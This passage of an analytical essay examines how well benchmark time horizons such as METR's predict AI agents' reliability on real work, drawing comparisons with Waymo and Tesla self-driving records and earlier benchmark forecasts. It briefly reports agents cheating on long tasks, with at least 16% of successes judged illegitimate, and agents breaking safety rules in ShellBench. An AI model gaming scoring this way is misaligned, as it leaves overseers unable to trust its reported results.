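Even when every model in a series runs with the same scaffold and scoring rules, the trend describes only the tasks in the test. METR chose tasks that a program can score, and much real work can't be scored that way. If agents do worse on real work by a constant factor, the projected date is later by a fixed number of months. If they also improve more slowly on real work, the delay is longer for more distant targets. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents complete the tasks of the companies' own researchers, which makes it possible to start telling the two cases apart.

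### What the tests leave out

Nathan Witkin's January 2026 critique, *Against the METR graph*, starts from five differences that METR had listed between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it.

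METR had also rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline. He is right that the figure is closer to real work. But it describes models from 2025 and earlier, the messier tasks may also have been longer, and a low success rate at one date doesn't show how fast the rate is rising.

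Clear instructions also make the tests easier. METR notes that its tasks are isolated, so they require no knowledge of an existing codebase. Anson Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, uses email to show how much such context matters. Most emails take a person a few minutes, and language models write good ones, yet people still write their own. The model lacks information such as what was said in last week's conversation and which offers the sender would accept.

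Work that passes automatic tests can still be unusable. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents fix problems in open-source programs. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* on the blog emptysqua.re, METR found that the people who maintain such programs would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions. If maintainers reject about half of the passing fixes, an agent that passes the tests 80% of the time would produce an acceptable fix only about 40% of the time.

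Scoring programs also tend to ignore damage agents cause outside the task. ShellBench, a newer benchmark, checks for side effects as well as results. It gives agents personal errands in a setting that includes emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, about 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety rule. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40% of the time.

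Side effects matter much more at high reliability. If a tenth of correct results come with a side effect, an agent that scores 70% on results alone really succeeds 63% of the time, a modest correction. An agent that scores 99% really succeeds 89% of the time, which lowers its reliability from two nines to slightly less than one.

Cheating especially inflates scores on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in spring 2026 METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Counting that share of successes as failures would lower a 50% score on such tasks to 42% or less.

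### Whose hours the horizon counts

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the accuracy of the human times used to calculate it. Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful human attempts for each of the 97 tasks in the middle of its range, mostly by people from its staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, so he suspects that they worked slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for speed, and Ho thinks the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up. METR dropped the failed attempts from its averages and says that treating them as evidence of longer tasks would have increased the measured lengths. It is therefore unclear whether the human times are too long or too short.

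A uniform error in the human times wouldn't change the doubling time, but the leaked answers that concern Witkin could. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection from which METR drew those 97, have public solutions. If newer models have memorised more of them, some of the measured growth isn't growth in ability. A flawed test can still track improvement if its flaws affect all models about equally, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers.

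For anyone applying the horizons to a workplace, the experience of the people who set the times matters more than their pay. They were skilled, but new to the particular code. Ramez Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay, that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. A task that METR lists at eight hours might take such a specialist 48 minutes. If a company's staff are that much faster and it measures tasks in their time, it will find its agents' horizons ten times shorter than METR's, even if the agents do as well as they did in the test.

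### Other kinds of work

Time horizons vary much more with the field than with how well human completion times are measured. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

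A benchmark can also overstate what computers can do in other work. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that a time horizon based on chess would have been hours or days in the early 1990s. A forecaster who extended that trend to office work would have predicted its automation far too early. Programming suits language models as chess suited computers, so a long horizon in either one is poor evidence about the rest of the economy.

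In the comments on Ho's essay, Kwa and another reader disagreed about whether such gaps stay constant. The other reader expected slower progress on tests that resemble paid work. Kwa predicted that these tests would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at a similar rate, though he also said that the rate varies significantly between fields.

The gap between benchmark results and real work could plausibly grow because of how models are trained. METR points out that developers can turn anything a program can score into a training exercise, and they train models heavily on such exercises. If that training mostly improves work with checkable answers, agents will improve faster on benchmarks than on work without checkable answers.

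### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from 6 September 2026, covered the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and tasks whose outcome it could not establish were excluded. OpenAI grouped the remaining tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

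The task lengths are estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. Keeping only tasks with a known outcome probably favours work that can be checked, so the record may share some of the benchmark's bias. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so a success didn't mean that the agent had worked alone.

The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared on 18 November and gave success rates for agents working on their own:

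| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing code to run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training models. For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

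Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Naam reads it as showing that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people are still involved in the parts that agents are taking over.

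### Naam's comparison

For OpenAI, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. He adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards because some researchers give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

To compare these figures with the benchmark trend, Naam infers the newest models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from the Epoch Capabilities Index, at about five points per doubling. For example, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, so a model five points above it would get eight. The inferred horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer than the real ones at those companies. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

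### Testing the comparison

The inferred horizons are the better supported half. At five index points per doubling, Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. OpenAI's own version of the index rises by 16.4 points a year, according to iXBT, which gives one doubling every 3.7 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that METR's latest measurement is 3.6 months.

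The level of Naam's inferred figures is plausible too. Faisal writes that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September, can finish tasks of about a working week on METR's new set, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. Metavert puts 80% horizons at between a quarter and a tenth of 50% horizons. For a 40-hour week that is 4 to 10 hours, a range that includes both figures. But the inference gets less certain further out. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's internal version of the index that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

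Much of the 33-fold gap could come from differences in how human time is measured. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to people who know its code, and such people are ten times faster than METR's testers, messy work would have to explain only about a threefold gap. But ten is the top of the range for that speed difference, and some of METR's human times are estimates.

Errors in the estimated lengths also shorten the 80% horizon, as Barry found in METR's data, even though people had timed many of those tasks. Impossible tasks shorten it too. If a tenth of the requests were impossible and the success curve were as flat as OpenAI's October figures imply, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about twice the raw one. Naam therefore had to make an adjustment, but he is right that it wouldn't close the gap, because a factor of two is only one doubling.

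Changes in what people delegate are harder to correct for. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks. Suppose half of the tasks in a group are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half are code for running models, with a 25% rate. The average success rate is 52%. If researchers trust the agents more and the coding share rises to 70%, the average falls to 41%, although the agents are as good as before.

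Researchers might equally move towards tasks that agents do well. The September post reports notable growth in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Such a shift would make the agents appear to improve faster than they did. The delegation effect is therefore not enough reason to dismiss Naam's slow trend, since the agents' real improvement may have been even slower.

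The series is also short, so its slow growth is weak evidence of a slower trend. At METR's pace, the benchmark horizon would have doubled only about once between June and October, and horizon estimates are often wrong by a factor of two.

OpenAI's published percentages offer a rough check over a slightly longer period. Fitting a log-logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at the middle of their groups on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives:

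| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness *β* | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents improved nearly as fast inside OpenAI as on METR's tasks. At 80%, they hardly improved at OpenAI, as Naam also found using a different calculation. The exact match at 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and the figure here doesn't. The gap between benchmark and real work may therefore stay almost constant at one success rate and widen quickly at another.

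The 80% row is sensitive to small errors, though, because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks it was fitted to. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time about 8 months. A change in the tasks delegated could easily cause an error larger than two percentage points. It is reasonable to suspect that the gap at 80% is widening, but Naam states this with more confidence than seven months of data allow.

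### METR's less tidy tasks

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update to METR's chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. The exponential trend continued on the tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting from MIT Technology Review.

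METR also gave the models work that depends on judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs as they might a colleague's proposal and considered none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser on the reliability scores, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results are good evidence of a gap because people with relevant expertise did the scoring, but they can't yet show whether the gap is closing. The projection formula can't start from a success rate of zero, and a forecaster needs scores for several generations of models on the same task to fit a slope. Going from no useful designs to one in ten would be real progress for an agent, but it can't be expressed as a doubling time.

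### Turning a gap into a delay

Suppose an agent's horizon on real work is *G* times shorter than on the benchmark, and both double every *D* months. Real work then reaches any given horizon later than the benchmark by

delay = D × log₂(G)

A 30-fold gap is 4.9 doublings, which is a delay of 20 months if the doubling time is 4 months, 34 months if it is 7 months, and about 14 months if it is the 89 days in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The 40- to 100-fold gap for operating a computer by sight is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months with a 4-month doubling time.

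The delay isn't very sensitive to the size of the gap. If the true gap is 15-fold or 60-fold instead of 30-fold, the date moves one doubling time earlier or later. Naam's critics can therefore accept much of his 33-fold figure and still expect real work to catch up within two or three years, as long as the gap stays constant.

If the gap is widening, the real horizon doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, so the forecaster has to use the current real horizon and its longer doubling time in the projection formula. For example, an agent might have an 80% horizon of 8 hours on the benchmark, doubling every 4 months, and 16 minutes on real work. This 30-fold gap is close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. The agent's benchmark horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 18 months.

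| Doubling time on real work | Real horizon reaches 8 hours | Real horizon reaches 167 hours | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 37 months | 30-fold |
| 6 months | 29 months | 56 months | 120-fold |
| 8 months | 39 months | 74 months | 240-fold |
| 12 months | 59 months | 111 months | 480-fold |

In the first row, the date for real work is the benchmark date plus a fixed delay. In the other rows, the delay depends on the target. If the horizon on real work doubles every 8 months, the delay is 39 months for an eight-hour horizon and 57 months for a horizon of one working month. A forecaster who corrects for a 30-fold gap but keeps the benchmark's doubling time will predict the working-month horizon about three years too early.

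An organisation can find out which row it is in by keeping a fixed list of its own kinds of work, giving agents the same mix in each round and having people check the results. Suppose agents succeed on half of those tasks now, with a success curve like OpenAI's in October. After eight months, the success rate would be 71% if the doubling time is 4 months and 61% if it is 8 months. The organisation would need to check a few hundred tasks in each round to tell those two results apart.

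## How the projections for self-driving cars turned out

Self-driving cars have a longer public reliability record than AI agents, long enough to test the projection formula over ten years. California's disengagement reports are a poor count of failures, but for years forecasters had little other data to fit a curve to. Piekniewski (2019), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, plotted them against human crash rates every year and explained that he did so only because no other comparison was available.

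### Waymo's miles per disengagement

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the most useful series. The last column of the table gives the doubling time calculated from each entry and the one before it. The table has no entries for 2022 or 2024.

| Reporting year | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Doubling time since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 341 | 1,240 | |
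| 2016 | 124 | 5,130 | 6 months |
| 2017 | 63 | 5,600 | 8 years |
| 2018 | about 110 | 11,000 | 1 year |
| 2019 | 110 | 13,200 | 4 years |
| 2020 | 21 | 29,900 | 10 months |
| 2021 | 292 | 7,900 | none (halved every 6 months) |
| 2023 | 212 | 17,300 | 21 months |
| 2025 | 174 | 19,200 | 13 years |

The figures up to 2018 come from Waymo's own *Accelerating the pace of learning* and Waymo (2019). The 2019 rate comes from Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the 2020 rate from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and the 2023 rate from Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*. Consumer Watchdog reports the figures for 2025, which were better than those for 2024.

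Depending on which two years are compared, Waymo's reliability doubled in six months, in thirteen years or not at all. Part of this variation is chance. With 124 disengagements in 2016 and 63 in 2017, the true change could have been anything from a doubling every 21 months to a slight deterioration. The change between those years is so small that rounding also matters. The doubling time is eight years with unrounded rates, but between six and seven with the rates Waymo published, 0.20 and 0.18 disengagements per thousand miles.

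Chance can't explain the fall in miles per disengagement in 2021. The 21 disengagements in 2020 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement, and the 2021 figure was 7,900. Waymo's test mileage in California fell by more than half in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then more than tripled in 2021. Waymo blamed the higher number of disengagements in 2021 on the introduction of a new vehicle. It had warned in 2019 that disengagements would follow whenever it entered new territory or added new skills, and said that it looked for difficult places on purpose. That is a sensible way to test a car, but it makes a yearly average almost meaningless as a measure of progress.

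Waymo's move to Arizona affects the 2017 figure. Hawkins notes in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing* that Waymo moved most of its fleet there that year, and its California miles fell from 636,000 to 352,000.

The reports also changed. According to Juliussen's *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (2024), every test car had a safety driver until 2019, and separate data on driverless tests began in 2021. A driverless car can disengage only because of a hardware or software fault, since it has no safety driver to take over out of caution.

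The California DMV's counts of test miles at first covered nearly all of Waymo's driving on the state's roads, but only a small part of it once its cars moved into commercial service. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) counted 9.1 million test miles for all companies in 2023, and its *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) counted 4.5 million for 2024. Waymo reported about 18.5 million driverless miles that year in San Francisco and Los Angeles alone.

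### What the formula would have predicted

The table below shows what a forecaster would have projected for 2025 at various dates by starting from the latest value and assuming that the average doubling time since 2015 would continue.

| Last year of data | Average doubling time | Forecast for 2025 (miles) | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 months | 1.8 billion | 92,000 |
| 2018 | 11 months | 1.8 million | 93 |
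| 2020 | 13 months | 720,000 | 38 |
| 2021 | 27 months | 27,000 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 25 months | 33,000 | 1.7 |

All five forecasts are too high. The forecast based on two data points is absurd, but the 2020 forecast is more troubling because it uses six yearly figures, each higher than the last, that fit a straight line fairly well on a logarithmic chart.

Even a projection with a reasonable uncertainty interval would have missed the 2021 result. Applying Farmer and Lafond's random-walk method to the five steps up to 2020 gives a central forecast of 57,000 miles per disengagement for 2021, with an 80% interval from 23,000 to 140,000. The lower end of the 95% interval is 11,000, still well above the actual figure of 7,900. The method estimates the size of likely shocks from past ones, so its intervals don't account for new kinds of change. In the years it was applied to, Waymo had never introduced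 a new vehicle on the scale it did in 2021 while also tripling the miles it drove.

The forecasts made after 2021 were much more accurate, though mainly because the fall had lowered the average growth rate to about the level where it stayed.

### Forecasting the date of human parity

In 2019 Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving shuttle company May Mobility, gave this kind of projection a name in his essay *Moore's Law for Self-Driving Vehicles*. The projection's target is the distance a human driver covers between failures.

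Figures published by February 2019 show that the projected date for matching human drivers depends on the period used to measure the trend and the human level chosen as the target. Waymo's miles per disengagement had doubled every 11 months since 2015, but only every 22 months since 2016. The rough rates that Templeton gave on Robohub in February 2019 include several possible human levels.

| Human yardstick | Date at 11 months per doubling | Date at 22 months per doubling |
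|---|---|---|
| Minor collision, every 100,000 miles | mid-2021 | early 2024 |
| Crash reported to the police, every 500,000 miles | autumn 2023 | mid-2028 |
| Fatal crash, every 80 million miles | 2030 | 2041 |

Projections from the same company's data therefore give dates from 2021 to 2041. Measured reliability has so far fallen short of all of them. In 2025 it was 19,200 miles, still a fifth of the easiest target, which the projections from both windows predicted it would pass by early 2024.

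Yet by then Waymo's cars had already passed human drivers on crashes, which people care about more than disengagements. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That is one per 780,000 miles, compared with Templeton's figure of one per 500,000 for human drivers. In 2023 the company's test cars disengaged every 17,300 miles, or about 45 times as often as the driverless cars crashed. Most disengagements would not have led to a crash, so a forecaster who treats the two as equal will predict parity too late, by the time it takes reliability to improve 45-fold. That is about 5.5 doublings, or between five and ten years at the two rates above.

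The ratio is too rough to use as a correction because it compares test cars with commercial ones on different roads. Templeton said in 2019 that Waymo's rate of *necessary* takeovers was much better than its 11,000 miles per disengagement, but the company had not published that rate for a long time. Forecasters could extrapolate only from the published disengagement figures.

### Promises, rides and miles

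Companies usually made their promises without presenting a trend curve. In 2016 Tesla said its cars needed little more than software work to become fully self-driving. In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that within a year a million Teslas would be reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted the promise the following month, along with a remark that Musk always thought the driverless car was about to arrive. In June 2026 Tesla owners were still supervising the system.

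Chris Urmson, who had helped to build Google's cars, made a far more accurate forecast in June 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected small deployments of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, robotaxis in a handful of cities within five to ten, and 30 to 50 years before they were everywhere. Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had about 300 cars in San Francisco in 2023, and by 2024 Waymo had cars running without drivers in four cities. Urmson predicted a staged rollout rather than a doubling time, and the rollout did happen in stages, though his ranges were broad enough that he was likely to be right.

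The forecasts on internet forums were about how much self-driving cars would be used, not how reliable they would be. In the summer of 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, shared data showing that the total miles driven by Cruise's autonomous cars were growing about tenfold a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, whose milestone was a million robotaxi rides a day, had called the industry's growth underwhelming. He then concluded that the milestone might arrive in 2025, sooner than he had expected.

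Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, according to company figures relayed by *Autonomous Vehicle News Desk* (2026). That is about 41,000 a day, or 4.6 doublings short of the projection. Cruise provided none, because it had closed. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and, instead of stopping, drove 20 feet to the kerb with the victim pinned underneath. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that California's regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the event, and that General Motors closed the company in December 2024. The trend that Barnett shared did not predict this, and no curve fitted to mileage data could have.

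Cruise's disengagement figures showed no sign of trouble either. In 2023 Cruise had a lower disengagement rate than Waymo, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, and had driven over two million driverless test miles, nearly twice as many.

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* made a shorter projection. Waymo's weekly rides went from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a doubling every five months, and would at that rate reach a million by early 2026. No weekly count is needed to see roughly how it came out. Waymo's cars drove about 120 million driverless miles in 2025 for those 15 million rides, or 8 miles per ride including the empty stretches. They drove another 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If the ratio held, that is about 480,000 rides a week, roughly one doubling short of the forecast. For a projection ten months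 ahead, an error of a factor of two is about what the earlier error formula would lead one to expect.

Growth has still been fast. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million requested trips in California in the last quarter of 2025, 40% more than in the previous quarter. In *Autonomous vehicle timeline*, Stewart estimated that Waymo drove 27 million autonomous miles in 2024, assumed that this was a quarter of all autonomous miles, and compared the total with the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. If autonomous mileage triples every year, as Waymo's did between 2014 and 2019, autonomous cars would do most of the driving by around 2034. If it grows by 75% a year, Waymo's average from 2014 to 2024, they would do so by about 2044.

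His starting value was too low, since Waymo reported about 39 million driverless miles for 2024 in its three largest cities. Correcting it makes his projected dates only four to eight months earlier, while the choice between two growth rates, both taken from Waymo's history, changes them by ten years. Mileage tripled again in 2025, which fits his faster case, but one year of growth is weak evidence for the next nine.

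### The crash record

Driverless miles are the best evidence so far on reliability, because no human driver affects the outcome. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind that people report to the police in its first million driverless miles. That count is consistent with a rate anywhere from one such crash per 140,000 miles to one per 4 million, a range that includes the human rate.

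Later comparisons use data from far more driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists the first two large peer-reviewed comparisons, and Waymo has since published updated results online.

| Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | |
| 56.7 million | | 85% |
| 170.7 million (to December 2025) | 82% | 92% |
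| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 95% |

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts from police records in the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where it drives most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the human rate there is probably too low and the comparison is, if anything, biased against Waymo.

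The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes by Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo's edition for December 2025 also counted three, over 100 million fewer miles. The count may have stayed the same by luck, or because Waymo marks a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

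*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of how to insure self-driving cars, cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

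IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which summarizes a study by Teoh and colleagues, gives the smallest reduction, 68%. That figure covers all crashes that a person would report to the police, including many with no injury. For injury crashes alone, the reduction is 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

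The injury column matters most for forecasting because it hardly changes. Total driverless mileage grew 38-fold between the first edition and the latest. If injuries per mile had followed Duane's power law with the slope of 0.4 used earlier, the rate would have fallen to less than a quarter of its original value. Instead it went from 20% of the human rate to 18%. Subtracting the December figures from the June ones gives about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for the first half of 2026, compared with 0.71 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

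The software may still have been improving, because Waymo was adding cities and harder streets throughout, and some crashes are beyond any car's control. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, and Waymo has only 48% fewer of them than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Even a car that never errs will sometimes be hit from behind, so its crash rate won't reach zero. An exponential curve keeps falling toward zero, which makes it a poor guide to crash rates once a system causes few crashes itself.

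The one attempt to measure a trend for the whole industry also found no clear improvement. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents by autonomous miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The average is 1.67 incidents per million miles, and the fitted rate roughly halves over the four years, but the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The rate itself is also unreliable because the incidents come from several states and the miles only from California.

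### How the service actually began

Companies began running cars without drivers in limited areas, without waiting for the reliability trend to reach the human level everywhere. Waymo's first permit to test without drivers in California, in late 2018, covered one county and required engineers to monitor the cars remotely, according to *Road to autonomous vehicles update* (2018), a weblog summary of the DMV's notice. IIHS dates the public driverless service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin. California authorities still approve each step. In November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo to expand to places including San Diego and Sacramento and to use a new vehicle there, and Waymo then had to file a new passenger safety plan with a second regulator.

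These dates and the disengagement record fit poorly with the idea that a service opens once its reliability passes a threshold. Waymo opened in San Francisco after its miles per disengagement had fallen from 29,900 to 7,900. It could do so because it chose the streets and could call on remote staff. Restricting where a car drives raises its reliability immediately, without any improvement in the software. The tenfold difference between suburbs and city centre in the earlier example equals more than three years of progress at one doubling a year.

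The answer to "When will self-driving cars be reliable enough?" was therefore different for Phoenix in 2020 and Sacramento in 2025, and there is still no answer for a snowy country road. A single projected date averages over all of these places. Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection to the crash record, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The record is strong evidence that a company can run cars in chosen cities more safely than people drive there, but little evidence about roads elsewhere. The disengagement curve did not show when cities would open or in what order.

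### Tesla's crowd-sourced tracker

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. Tesla's cars contributed no autonomous test miles to the California reports that Hawkins described in 2018, so outsiders rely on the FSD Community Tracker, where owners record their own disengagements. The tracker's main figure is miles per critical disengagement, meaning one that the owner considers necessary for safety.

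That figure rose about twentyfold with version 14.1, to 9,300 miles of city driving, then fell most of the way back with version 14.2. Roth downloaded the underlying data for 387 testers and, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, considered three explanations for the drop: new and inexperienced users, worse software, and too little data.

Roth blames the apparent collapse on thin data, and he is probably right. Only a small early-access group had version 14.1. If the 9,300-mile figure came from a single critical disengagement in 9,300 miles of driving, its 95% interval would run from about 1,700 miles to more than 360,000. Roth's later estimate for version 14, 1,500 to 2,000 miles, is around the bottom of that range. The tracker also covers dozens of versions, and the highest of many noisy readings is nearly always inflated by chance. The drop was mostly an unusually good early reading followed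 by an ordinary one.

He rules out the other two explanations too quickly. Version 14.2 came with a free month's trial for about 1.5 million cars, so the group of testers changed at the same time as the software. Suppose, for illustration, that experienced testers have a critical disengagement every 4,000 miles and newcomers every 1,000. If experienced testers drive 90% of the miles, the tracker shows about 3,100 miles per critical disengagement. If their share falls to 30%, the figure drops to about 1,300, even though the software is identical.

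Roth tested this by removing drivers with less than 50 miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by at most half a percentage point, which he treats as negligible. But if critical disengagements occur on about 1% of drives, a change of half a point is equal to half the failure rate.

To test whether the software got worse, Roth follows 17 testers who used both version 13 and version 14, and finds that 12 of them did as well or better on the newer one. But the drop in question happened between 14.1 and 14.2, so a comparison of 13 with 14 can't detect it. The test also included only people with at least one critical disengagement on each version, which leaves out those for whom the car had stopped making serious mistakes. Roth admits that the sample is narrow, and he identifies one real setback, in version 14.3.2, which the next release began to fix.

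The tracker's figure for version 14 is 1,950 miles, and Roth's target of 48,000 is more than 24 times that. He fits a line to six readings, weighting the newest most heavily, and gets a doubling time of 0.97 years. He projects that Tesla will reach the target around 2031, with a range from 2030 to 2033.

Roth's target is Waymo's 2020 figure of about 30,000 city miles per disengagement, adjusted for Tesla's mix of roads. That figure comes from 21 disengagements in the pandemic year. If he had used the following year's 7,900 miles, the same trend line would reach the target around the start of 2029. His date range is also too narrow for his own fit. He says the 90% interval is about a hundredfold wide by 2032, which is 6.6 doublings, or more than six years at his rate, but he allows only three. The model also leaves out driving on chosen streets with remote help, which is how Waymo started.

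Without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can turn the counts in federal crash reports into a rate for each version, so the reports don't provide an independent check on the tracker. The counts would have risen after version 14.2 even if reliability had stayed the same, because many more cars were using the system.

Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD on. Roth divides that by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. That ratio depends on the owners as much as on the car, because the owners were watching the road and each critical disengagement is a moment when one of them took over. The crash rate with nobody watching could be many times higher, but neither the tracker nor the crash reports can show how much higher.

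## How forecasters of machine learning have used these trends

Projections of Waymo's miles per disengagement were all too high. Forecasts of AI test scores have a shorter record and have more often been too low. Forecasts of how reliably AI would do ordinary work have been too high, like the Waymo projections, so forecasts of test scores and of reliability need to be scored separately.

### Benchmark forecasts before 2025

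In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their forecasts with the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
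| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 (actions in video clips) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The large forecasting error on MATH was due to Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Forecasters could not have predicted that training from earlier scores. The only forecast that proved too high was for the one benchmark of the four that tested robustness, which used images altered slightly to fool the system.

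David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well extrapolation works in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He plotted scores against training compute and used the results of smaller models to predict those of larger ones. Over a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions were off by 6 percentage points for the average score across many tasks and by 18 for single tasks. These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. Anyone using the method also has to predict how much compute the next model will get.

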